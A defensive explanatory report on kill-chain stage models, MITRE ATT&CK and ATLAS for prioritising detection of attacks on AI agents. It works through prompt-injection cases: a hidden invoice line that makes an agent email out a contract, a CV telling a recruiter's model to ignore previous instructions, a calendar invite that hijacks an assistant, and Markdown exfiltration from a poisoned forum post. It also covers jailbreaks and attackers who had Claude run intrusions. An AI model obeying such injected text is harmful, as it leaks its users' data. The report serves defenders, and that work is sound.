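# Kill-chain models for attacks on AI systems and their use in setting detection priorities

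## Kill chains, AI agents and detection rules explained

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a series of stages, each of which the defender may detect or block. The idea comes from military targeting. In 2011, three network defenders applied it to intrusions into corporate and government computers. Since 2025, several groups have adapted the kill chain to attacks on language models, the agents that companies build around them, and the data and tools those agents use. Security teams cannot examine everything with equal care, so they have to give some stages or techniques higher detection priority, and a model that divides an attack into stages looks like a natural place to start.

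### The seven stages of an intrusion

US military doctrine breaks the engagement of a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It calls the process a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes a network intruder's work as a chain for the defender to interrupt. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which faced well-funded intruders who came back after every failure. The table shows the paper's seven stages alongside an attack that the company's incident response team caught on March 3, 2009.

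| Stage | What the attacker does | The March 2009 intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Picked five employees and copied a genuine PDF from the website of an aerospace institute |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a remote-access program into one file | Hid an encrypted backdoor in a PDF, along with the harmless original |
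| Delivery | Sends the file to the target | Emailed it from a Yahoo account in the name of a real member of the institute's staff |
| Exploitation | Gets the hidden code to run | Relied on an Adobe Acrobat flaw that Adobe had announced in February and had not yet patched |
| Installation | Plants a backdoor so that access lasts | Set the PDF to write the backdoor to disk among the files of Internet Explorer |
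| Command and control (C2) | Opens a channel for new orders | Set the backdoor to report to an outside server through ordinary web requests |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | Never got this far |

The paper's central claim is that an attacker has to complete every stage, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". Lockheed Martin's current page on the model, *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, still describes seven steps that an adversary must complete.

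A later attempt by the same attackers illustrates the paper's claim that this favoured the defender. On March 23 they sent a PowerPoint file with an exploit that neither Microsoft nor any defender had seen before. But they reused the backdoor, the C2 server and the internet address from which they logged in to their webmail. The team knew these from the earlier attempts, so it blocked the attack at delivery despite the new exploit.

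The claim holds only if the attacker must pass through every stage and the defence at the chosen stage stops the attack rather than just detecting it.

### Goals and methods in ATT&CK

The "delivery" stage covers email attachments, malicious websites and USB sticks, which all leave different traces, so people who write detection rules need a finer description. The most widely used one is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US research organisation MITRE began in 2013. According to *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), it grew out of exercises on a live part of MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. The two teams needed a common vocabulary to measure how well detection was working.

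ATT&CK has two main levels. A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a way of reaching it; MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* call them the "why" and the "how". For example, getting hold of passwords is a tactic (Credential Access), and extracting them from the operating system is one technique for doing so. ATT&CK classifies actions by goal, so deleting files to hide an intrusion falls under a different tactic from deleting them to hurt the victim, even if the command is the same. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. For October, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques in the edition for corporate networks.

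The main difference from the kill chain is that ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order. An intruder may steal a password, use it to reach a second machine and steal more passwords there. Many intrusions also skip some of the tactics. MITRE regards the two models as complementary. Strom and colleagues write that high-level models such as the kill chain help people understand an adversary's goals but do a poor job of connecting individual actions to the relevant data and defences. ATT&CK makes that connection but leaves out the sequence, so a list of the techniques in an incident does not by itself show which came first or which made the next one possible. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques against AI systems, is also organised into tactics and techniques.

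### One request through an AI agent

A language model only takes in a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of text) and produces more tokens. An agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools. It can act only because ordinary software around the model carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this software for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An office agent would work in much the same way.

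Suppose an employee writes, "Check this invoice against our contract with the supplier, and email them if the amounts differ." The software first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their descriptions, and the employee's message. Every message has a role label that indicates how much weight the model should give it. In Codex, the roles from highest to lowest priority are system, developer, user and assistant, where assistant messages are the model's own earlier answers.

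The agent also needs the contract, which it gets through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. The employee's request, the invoice and the contract are now all in the context window, which is the text and other input available to the model when it produces an answer.

The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a single request to a tool with its parameters. Here the call might name the email tool and give a recipient, a subject and a message. The software, not the model, executes the call. It then appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the loop until the model produces a message for the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Some tools belong to the agent, and others come through the Model Context Protocol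 (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to outside tools and data. The agent's own protections may not cover MCP tools. In Codex, for example, the sandbox restricts file and network access for the built-in command-line tool, but MCP tools must enforce their own limits.

When the employee sends a second message, the prompt also includes the earlier messages, tool calls and results. A sentence from the invoice therefore stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the conversation grows so long that the software replaces it with a summary. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes for use in later conversations. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn that each of these components, including memory, gives an attacker another way in.

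### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

SQL injection is a related weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, such as a search box, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the typed text, so the database engine can never treat the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent defence. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that process has no separate category for instructions.

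Developers use role labels to add the missing category through training, but the labels work only partly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. David C expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. He also warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

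Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing the attacker's instructions in the context window. The injection is direct if the attacker types them in as the user, and indirect if they arrive in content that the system reads. The US standards body NIST makes the same distinction (reported in Swaney, 2024). David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The applicant never has access to the recruiter's system. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect injection as a new line of attack and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

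In the invoice case, a dishonest supplier could add a line in white text asking the agent to forward the contract to an outside address. The employee would see a normal invoice. The harm depends mostly on the agent's tools, and David C advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. An attacker gains much less from an agent that can only read and summarise than from one that can send email.

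A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. It differs from prompt injection, though one message can be both. The white text in the invoice doesn't need to overcome a refusal, because sending email is part of the agent's job.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

In the attacks described so far, the AI system is the target. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that intruders have different aims in such attacks. Traditionally, intruders seek higher privileges and access to more machines. Against an AI system, they may instead want to control its output, slow it down, make it less accurate or flood its operators with false positives.

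News reports about "AI attacks" often mean something else: people who use a model as a tool against ordinary targets. The most detailed public account of this comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations spread over all 14 tactics that the catalogue then had. (The fifteenth appeared in April 2026, when MITRE divided Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, a change announced in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month.)

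Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop attack capabilities, chiefly malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from the first compromised machine to others. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although Anthropic acknowledges that its own improved detection may explain part of the rise. The most dangerous actor in the set, a group that spied on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries, used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because it had built software through which Claude chained the techniques together and carried out most of them without waiting for a human. ATT&CK has no identifier for that kind of orchestration.

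The sample consists of accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the percentages don't reliably describe AI-using attackers in general. They don't cover attacks on AI systems. Knowing that criminals often use Claude to write malware does little to help a company detect whether a poisoned invoice has hijacked its agent. The available evidence also differs, because Anthropic could read the attackers' prompts, while the victims had only their own network records. MITRE's October 2026 release seems to make a similar distinction between attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, since it announces both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques.

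### Telemetry, rules and alerts

Telemetry is the record of events that detection relies on. On an office computer, these events include programs starting and the network connections they open. For an agent, David C suggests recording tool use and other calls to outside services, and possibly the model's full input and output. A detection rule is logic that raises an alert when telemetry matches a pattern, and an alert is a notice that something may need a response, usually from a human analyst. The October 2025 version of ATT&CK added material for such rules, which SecurityWeek (2025) described as high-level detection strategies and platform-specific detection logic. MITRE calls the platform-specific logic "analytics", and the current edition for corporate networks has 1,770 of them.

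Not all telemetry should trigger a detection rule. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to work out where they are in a network, and support staff run it every day to fix connections. It makes sense to record each use because an investigator may want it later, but alerting on each use would give analysts more alerts than they could handle.

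Two measures describe how well a rule does:

- Recall = attacks that raise an alert ÷ all attacks
- Precision = alerts that are attacks ÷ all alerts

An agent might make 100,000 tool calls in a week, 20 of them caused by attackers. If a rule raises an alert on 15 of those 20 calls and on 485 harmless ones, its recall is 75%, but its precision is only 3% (15 of 500 alerts), even though it flags only about one in 200 harmless calls. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary activity produces far more false alerts than true ones. Loosening the rule to catch the other five malicious calls would usually lower its precision further.

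Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Analysts can work out precision by investigating the alerts they receive, but nobody has a list of the attacks that raised no alert. To estimate recall, a team has to stage its own attacks and count how many the rule detects. The more closely those attacks resemble real ones, the more reliable the estimate.

Detecting an attack is separate from preventing it. Hutchins and colleagues list "detect" as one of six things a defender can do at each stage, along with deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, monitoring software on the victim's computer can detect the exploit, while a patch denies it. The same choice exists for an agent. A rule might raise an alert whenever the agent emails a contract to an unfamiliar address, or the software might refuse to send to any address outside an approved list. Refusing works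 even if nobody is watching, but it also blocks legitimate emails to new suppliers. An alert lets those emails through, but somebody has to act on it in time to stop an attack. If an analyst reads the alert an hour after the contract has gone out, it is too late to prevent that attack, though the recorded details may still help to stop the next attempt.

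## Four stage models of attacks on AI systems

Lockheed Martin's seven stages describe an intruder who gets a malicious file to run on a computer and then installs a backdoor. The dishonest supplier's invoice attack doesn't fit these stages well. The supplier exploits no software flaw, installs nothing, and may never need a channel for sending the agent new instructions, because the agent emails the contract out by itself. Between September 2025 and July 2026, four groups published stage models that can describe such attacks. Two cover AI applications in general, one covers an agent called OpenClaw, and one covers agents that use tools through MCP.

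### Models for AI applications in general

The chip maker NVIDIA, which also sells software for building AI applications, published its AI Kill Chain in September 2025, in *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*. It has five stages:

1. Recon: the attacker maps the system, including its tools, memory and guardrails and the routes by which outside data reaches the model.
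2. Poison: the attacker places malicious input where the model will process it.
3. Hijack: the model takes in that input and produces output that serves the attacker.
4. Persist: the malicious input survives in the session history, the agent's memory or plan, or a shared database.
5. Impact: the model's output causes effects outside the model, such as a payment or a data leak.

NVIDIA adds a loop, "iterate/pivot", for agents that plan and act on their own. An attacker who has hijacked such an agent can use it to poison more data sources, rewrite its goals, or make it fetch new instructions each time it runs. The model therefore has no separate stages for lateral movement and C2. Its poison stage is unusually broad, covering tampering with training data and even stickers that mislead a self-driving car's vision system.

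The name "AI Kill Chain" also refers to a different model. In August 2025, Willison reported in *The Summer of Johann* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had coined it for a three-step pattern. A prompt injection turns the system into a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own legitimate permissions on someone else's behalf, and the system then calls a tool without asking anyone. In *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Rehberger applied the pattern to the coding agent Devin. An injected prompt could lead Devin to open its machine to the internet.

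Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that the term "prompt injection" makes a long operation sound like a single flaw. They call the malicious prompts "promptware", by analogy with malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: malicious instructions enter the AI system, either directly or in content that it retrieves.
2. Privilege escalation: the attacker jailbreaks the model.
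3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt gets the model to reveal its data, connected services and abilities.
4. Persistence: the instructions lodge in the agent's long-term memory or in data that it relies on.
5. Command and control (C2): the application fetches fresh orders from the internet.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, devices or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets a result, such as stolen data, money or control of a machine.

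This model begins when the prompt arrives, so it leaves out the attacker's preparation. It also leaves out attacks that don't work through prompts, such as tampering with training data.

Schneier and colleagues don't expect every attack to include all seven stages. They describe C2 as "not strictly required", and reconnaissance is unnecessary if the attacker wrote the prompt for a known application. In one of their two examples, researchers put a malicious prompt in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant took in the prompt, and it later opened Zoom and streamed video of the victim. In the other example, an email made an email assistant copy the malicious prompt into new messages. Schneier and colleagues found neither reconnaissance nor C2 in either attack. Stages can also merge. The invitation gave the attacker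 initial access and persistence at once because it stayed in the victim's calendar.

### Models for OpenClaw and for MCP

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps, browser, files and command line. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, examined 470 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that researchers filed against it between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Their kill chain takes five tactics from ATT&CK and adds context manipulation:

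1. Initial access: malicious content crosses the system's input boundary, for example in a chat message or a plug-in.
2. Context manipulation: the attacker corrupts what the model reasons from, so that it produces the output the attacker wants.
3. Execution: the agent issues tool calls or commands that it would not otherwise make.
4. Credential access: the attacker obtains passwords or access tokens that reach beyond the agent's original privileges.
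5. Privilege escalation: the attacker uses those credentials, or a weakness in the agent's rules, to run more powerful commands.
6. Impact: the attacker reaches the objective on the user's machine or beyond it.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that context manipulation has no equivalent in ATT&CK, because the attacker doesn't have to run code or bypass a control. The resulting tool call looks legitimate to the software that enforces the agent's permissions. In one of their cases, the instructions in an add-on posing as a Yahoo Finance tool told the agent that the user first had to install another program, which was malware. The agent would pass this on to the user as a normal requirement. The context manipulation stage is new compared with ATT&CK, but it largely overlaps with the hijack stage that NVIDIA had published the year before.

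The OpenClaw chain has no stage for reconnaissance, persistence, C2 or lateral movement, though the paper covers some of these activities under other headings. It classes poisoning the agent's session history as context manipulation and a lasting backdoor as impact. Attacks that pass from one agent to another appear in a separate list of ten attack surfaces, which the paper cross-tabulates with the six stages. The lack of a C2 stage is odd, because Suwansathit and colleagues use Lockheed Martin's delivery, exploitation and C2 stages instead of their own to describe the paper's main exploit, which combines three advisories to run code on the user's machine.

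Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, while 119 concern the channels through which messages arrive. Many of those 119 are ordinary software flaws. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, if the owner had approved a user with the ID "alice", anyone could get past the list of approved senders by changing their display name to "alice". The advisories are reports of flaws, not attacks, so they can't be used to measure how often attackers manipulate the context. But they show that a chain for this agent needs conventional stages such as credential access, which NVIDIA's model and promptware lack.

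The fourth model comes from a proposal for monitoring software that would sit between an agent and its MCP servers, the programs that provide its tools. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, published the design in July 2026 but had not built it. They define each stage by what the monitor could observe:

1. Reconnaissance: requests for lists of tools, and quick trials of several tools.
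2. Trust building: harmless calls that establish a clean record.
3. Injection: instructions in a tool's output, or a mismatch between its description and what it returns.
4. Escalation: a move from reading to writing, or to more sensitive data.
5. Lateral movement: calls that cross between servers, change the MCP configuration or start other agents.
6. Exfiltration: a call that sends out data the agent has read.

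Trust building makes sense for MCP because whoever runs a server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it. In one of the paper's scenarios, the attacker offers a tool that supplies harmless facts, then changes its definition so that the victim's WhatsApp messages go to the attacker. Another scenario skips this stage, and the attacker lists the agent's tools and then targets its passwords and keys.

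A drawback of defining stages by observable signs is that harmless calls get attack labels. In one scenario, a developer's agent lists the available repositories on GitHub and then reads a bug report containing malicious instructions. Narayan and colleagues label the first call reconnaissance, although the attacker does not yet influence the agent. In a bank-fraud scenario, they label looking up existing payees as trust building and transferring the money as exfiltration. The chain has no stage for persistence or C2, and its last stage describes data theft better than other kinds of harm.

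### The stages side by side

The table groups the stages by what the attacker does. A dash means that the model has no separate stage for that activity.

| What the attacker does | NVIDIA | Promptware | OpenClaw | ChainWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the system before entry | Recon | – | – | Reconnaissance |
| Builds a record of harmless behaviour | – | – | – | Trust building |
| Gets malicious content into the system | Poison | Initial access | Initial access | Injection |
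| Gets the model to follow it | Hijack | Initial access, privilege escalation | Context manipulation | Injection |
| Has the model survey its own surroundings | – | Reconnaissance | – | – |
| Uses the agent to reach more sensitive tools or data | Hijack | – | Execution, credential access, privilege escalation | Escalation |
| Makes the instructions last | Persist | Persistence | – | – |
| Sends new orders | Iterate/pivot | C2 | – | – |
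| Spreads to other users or systems | Iterate/pivot | Lateral movement | – | Lateral movement |
| Reaches the goal | Impact | Actions on objective | Impact | Exfiltration |

Some stages have the same name in different models but mean different things. Privilege escalation in promptware means getting a model to do things it would normally refuse. In the OpenClaw chain, it means gaining the ability to run commands that were previously unavailable. ChainWatch's escalation stage requires neither. An agent shows one of its signs by reading one file and then editing another, even if its permissions allow both. A company that added up "escalation" alerts from tools based on different models would therefore be counting different kinds of behavior.

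### One forum post under four models

NVIDIA illustrates its stages with an attack on a RAG application that answers questions from a database of documents. The attacker reads the public documentation, which suggests that the database holds valuable documents behind access controls. By experimenting with the application, the attacker also finds that it collects comments from a public developer forum and doesn't remove certain characters that are invisible to people but readable by the model.

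The attacker then writes a forum post with instructions hidden in those characters, and the application copies the post into its database. When another user later asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the post along with internal documents. The model follows the hidden instructions and encodes the documents in its answer using Markdown, a formatting language for text, links and images. When the user's browser displays the answer, it sends a request containing the documents to the attacker's server.

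The NVIDIA column below gives the company's own labels. The labels in the other columns come from applying each model's definitions to the same events. The ChainWatch column assumes the application retrieves documents through MCP.

| Event | NVIDIA | Promptware | OpenClaw | ChainWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker reads the documentation and tests the application | Recon | – | – | Reconnaissance, if the tests involve tool calls |
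| The attacker posts on the forum, and the application stores the post | Poison | Initial access | Initial access | – |
| The post stays in the database | Persist | Persistence | – | – |
| The application retrieves the post, and the model follows it | Hijack | Initial access, perhaps privilege escalation | Context manipulation | Injection |
| The browser sends the documents to the attacker | Impact | Actions on objective | Impact | Exfiltration |

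All four models label the takeover and the leak, but they differ on the preparation and the stored post. A label doesn't guarantee that a tool could detect the event. ChainWatch would monitor only traffic between the agent and its MCP servers, so it would miss the browser's request to the attacker, even though exfiltration is one of its stages.

The example also departs from NVIDIA's order, in which persistence follows the hijack. Here persistence begins first, because the post is in the database before any user triggers it. A defender who searched the database in the meantime could find the post before it did any harm. The example doesn't include the iterate/pivot loop, because the application follows a fixed sequence of steps.

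A more recent model gives more attention to the delay between planting an instruction and triggering it. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and proposed a lifecycle with six stages:

1. Insertion: the attacker puts malicious content in a web page, memory entry, tool description or similar place.
2. Exposure and selection: the agent comes across the content.
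3. Interpretation and planning: the agent treats the content as an instruction, as evidence or as coming from an authority.
4. Activation and action: the content leads to a tool call, a command or another side effect.
5. Persistence and propagation: the attack lasts or spreads.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: the defender responds.

There is no reconnaissance stage, and the last stage is the defender's work instead of the attacker's. In the forum example, NVIDIA's hijack stage covers exposure, interpretation and activation. Separating these steps is useful because a model may read a malicious post and ignore it. The log can show that the application retrieved the post, but an analyst has to infer from the model's later behaviour whether it treated the text as an instruction.

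### Where reconnaissance belongs

NVIDIA puts reconnaissance first because an attacker with more knowledge of a system can plan a more precise attack. In promptware, reconnaissance comes third. The injected prompt gets the model to describe what it can reach and then work out the next step, so the attacker doesn't have to probe the system in person. This suits an attacker who plants a prompt on a web page without knowing which application will read it.

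An attack can include both of these activities, either one or neither. ATT&CK treats them as separate tactics. Reconnaissance covers gathering information to plan an intrusion, and Discovery covers exploring a system from the inside. The forum attacker needed only reconnaissance, because the earlier tests had already shown where to put the instructions and how to get the documents out.

A model that includes reconnaissance only before or only after the initial compromise can give a misleading picture of an attack. According to Schneier and colleagues, the calendar attack involved no reconnaissance. But the text of the invitation named the exact function that Google's assistant uses to open a link, so the researchers clearly knew something about the assistant beforehand. Learning this would count as recon in NVIDIA's model. However, if an injected prompt made an agent list its files and then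 steal one, that model would put both actions under hijack, and the file listing, a warning sign of the theft, would have no separate label.

The ChainWatch paper describes its chain as promptware with two extra stages before injection, reconnaissance and trust building. Since promptware already had a reconnaissance stage, Narayan and colleagues have in effect moved it ahead of injection, and their chain has no stage for probing afterward. Yet their main sign of reconnaissance, a request for the list of tools, would look the same if a hijacked model made it. An analyst would need to know whether the agent had already read something malicious to tell the two apart.

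The distinction affects where a defender should look. Probing from outside may show up as strange questions from an unfamiliar account, although an attacker who only reads public documentation leaves no trace in the application. Probing by a hijacked model happens in an ordinary user's session, among that user's legitimate requests.

### Whether takeover is one stage or two

The NVIDIA, OpenClaw and ChainWatch kill chains each have a single stage in which the model comes under the attacker's influence. Promptware has two stages for this. In the first, the attacker's instructions enter the system, and in the second, a jailbreak overcomes the model's safety training. Schneier and colleagues compare the jailbreak to an intruder moving from a standard user account to an administrator account, and write that it "unlocks the full capability of the underlying model".

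That comparison works when the model would otherwise refuse, but it works less well for the forum post. The application could already read the internal documents and was supposed to use them in its answers, so the attacker needed no new permissions.

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, separates two things that researchers call privilege escalation. Alignment bypass gets past the model's refusals, for example by telling it to play a character with no rules. Capability abuse steers an agent into misusing permissions it already has. An attack can involve one, both or neither. McHugh classes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, as primarily capability abuse, because Copilot already had access to the data.

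McHugh agrees with the promptware paper that injection and jailbreaking are different. But when matching the paper's stages to the parts of a prompt injection, McHugh allows privilege escalation to mean either alignment bypass or capability abuse, treats every stage as optional and notes that the stages need not run in order. The promptware paper also uses privilege escalation more broadly than its own definition suggests. Its classification of 36 incidents and studies includes plain instructions to ignore earlier orders under that stage, along with an entry for EchoLeak. Used so broadly, the stage applies to almost any successful takeover and adds little to the initial access stage.

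The narrower meaning is more useful for detection, as long as the stage stays optional. If a model refuses an injected instruction, the refusal may alert the defender to an attack in progress. An attack that relies on capability abuse may never trigger a refusal, so a team that watched only for jailbreaks could miss both EchoLeak and the forum post.

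## MITRE ATLAS and ATT&amp;CK, and what it means to cover a technique

The stage models have five to seven stages each, and a stage such as "hijack" is too broad to turn into a detection rule. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques against AI systems, divides attacks much more finely. Security teams often use such catalogues as checklists, marking each technique they have a rule for and calling the share of marked techniques their coverage. That figure depends on what the catalogue includes and how much a rule has to detect before the team marks the technique.

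### What ATLAS contains

MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the public repository behind the catalogue, holds tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. Tactics and techniques work as they do in ATT&CK, on which MITRE modelled ATLAS. A mitigation is a measure that prevents a technique or limits its effect. A case study describes an incident or a research demonstration as a series of techniques in the order they were used.

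The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and two exist only in ATLAS.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about the AI system to plan an attack | ATT&CK |
| Resource Development | Obtain accounts, infrastructure, AI models or other resources | ATT&CK |
| Initial Access | Get into the AI system | ATT&CK |
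| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to the model | ATLAS |
| Execution | Run malicious code hidden in AI files or software | ATT&CK |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | ATT&CK |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | ATT&CK |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by security software that uses AI | ATT&CK |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | ATT&CK |
| Discovery | Learn about the AI environment from inside | ATT&CK |
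| Lateral Movement | Move through the AI environment | ATT&CK |
| Collection | Gather AI files and related information | ATT&CK |
| AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target | ATLAS |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised AI systems | ATT&CK |
| Exfiltration | Steal AI files or information about the AI system | ATT&CK |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or erode confidence in them | ATT&CK |

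AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to typing questions into a product that uses the model. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on or crafting the input that will mislead the real one.

In NVIDIA's forum post example, the attacker's trial questions to the application would count as AI Model Access, and writing the post with its invisible characters would count as AI Attack Staging. None of the four stage models separates these steps. NVIDIA puts the trial questions under recon and has no stage for writing the post, which most resembles Lockheed Martin's weaponization. A defender can log the trial questions at the application but can't observe the writing, which the attacker does on their own computer. MITRE acknowledges that attackers can do some staging offline, which makes that staging hard to mitigate.

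Several of the ATLAS tactic definitions seem to date from when the main worry was attacks on models that classify images or files. The examples under Persistence are poisoned training data and manipulated models. Execution means running malicious code, but an agent that emails a contract to a dishonest supplier runs no malicious code. ATLAS includes techniques for agents, but a defender who reads only the tactic descriptions could easily underestimate how much of the catalogue applies to agents.

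ATLAS has separate tactics for C2 and lateral movement. MITRE created the C2 tactic in April 2024 and the lateral movement tactic in October 2025, so older descriptions of ATLAS may lack them. The lateral movement entry lists places an intruder might go next, including stores of trained models, training pipelines and the databases that RAG applications search. According to the entry, agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

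Under command and control (C2), MITRE's *AI Agent* technique describes how an attacker can use an agent the victim already runs. A prompt injection changes the agent's behaviour, and the agent then uses its own tools to fetch and carry out the attacker's commands. The attacker can keep control by changing the agent's configuration or poisoning its context. ATLAS lists each of these as a separate technique, so one attack on one agent may involve three or more entries.

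The two catalogues no longer match exactly. In ATT&CK, MITRE has split Defense Evasion into two tactics, while ATLAS still has the single tactic. A team that reports on both catalogues together has to decide where each ATLAS evasion technique belongs.

### Growth since late 2025

The release that MITRE dates to September 2025 was the first to include a set of techniques focused on agents. The November figures below come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log, and the May figures come from CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

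| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | 57 |

The number of techniques rose by about half in eight months. Between September and November alone, sub-techniques rose from 46 to 56 and mitigations from 26 to 32.

MITRE developed the first agent techniques with Zenity, a company that specialises in securing AI agents and had already published its own matrix of attacks on them. Other additions came from Secure AI, a project in which MITRE works with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project phase that ended in April 2026 helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies.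 MITRE now releases a new version every month.

Some of ATLAS's growth concerns attacks that don't target the victim's AI system. Zenity contributed a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API as its C2 channel, so the attackers could hide their orders among ordinary traffic to OpenAI. ATLAS added a new technique, AI Service API, based on this case. A company could be a victim of SesameOp without running any agent of its own, so a detection rule for it would belong on the company's computers and network.

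A team's coverage percentage also changes as the catalogue grows. Suppose a team had rules for 33 of the 66 techniques in September 2025, or 50% coverage. With the same rules, its coverage would have dropped to 33% by May 2026, although it could still detect everything it could before. Comparisons over time only make sense if the team uses the same release throughout or recalculates the older figure.

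Not every technique is relevant to every company. Recent releases of ATLAS label techniques by platform: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and ordinary enterprise systems. A company that only runs a model to spot fraudulent payments can leave out the techniques that require an agent, which makes its coverage percentage more meaningful than one based on the full catalogue.

### What the maturity levels measure

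Since September 2025, ATLAS has also given each technique a maturity level, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. There are three:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a staged attack or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Cunningham and Dotter present the filter for these levels as a way to prioritise emerging versus mature threats. It helps a team separate attacks that have happened from those that researchers have only tried in a laboratory. But a team can learn little from the levels about how common a technique is, because one incident is enough to make it "realized" and further incidents don't change its level.

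The reconnaissance entries illustrate this. In the July 2026 release, searching pre-print repositories for a company's research papers is rated "demonstrated", while reading its technical blog or its articles in academic journals is rated only "feasible". Attackers can do all three with a web browser. The different ratings presumably reflect which activities appear in documented cases, since attackers who read pre-prints probably read blogs too.

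The levels may also lag behind actual use for techniques that leave few traces. If victims don't notice an attack, nobody writes it up, and the technique stays at "feasible" or "demonstrated" however often attackers use it. A team that watched only for "realized" techniques would tend to concentrate on attacks that somebody already knows how to detect.

### ATT&CK's new AI techniques and the missing detection advice

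ATT&CK itself now covers some attacks on AI. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article for a Japanese security news site, lists prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents among the additions in version 20, which MITRE released on October 13, 2026. According to MITRE's list of changes, the release also includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but in that case the attackers used AI rather than targeting it.

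The overlap matters because ATT&CK offers help with detection that ATLAS seems to lack. ATT&CK's edition for corporate networks has 703 detection strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so the new AI techniques probably have them too. Each strategy leads to an average of about two and a half analytics for particular platforms. The edition also describes 106 data components, which are kinds of telemetry such as process creation or file changes.

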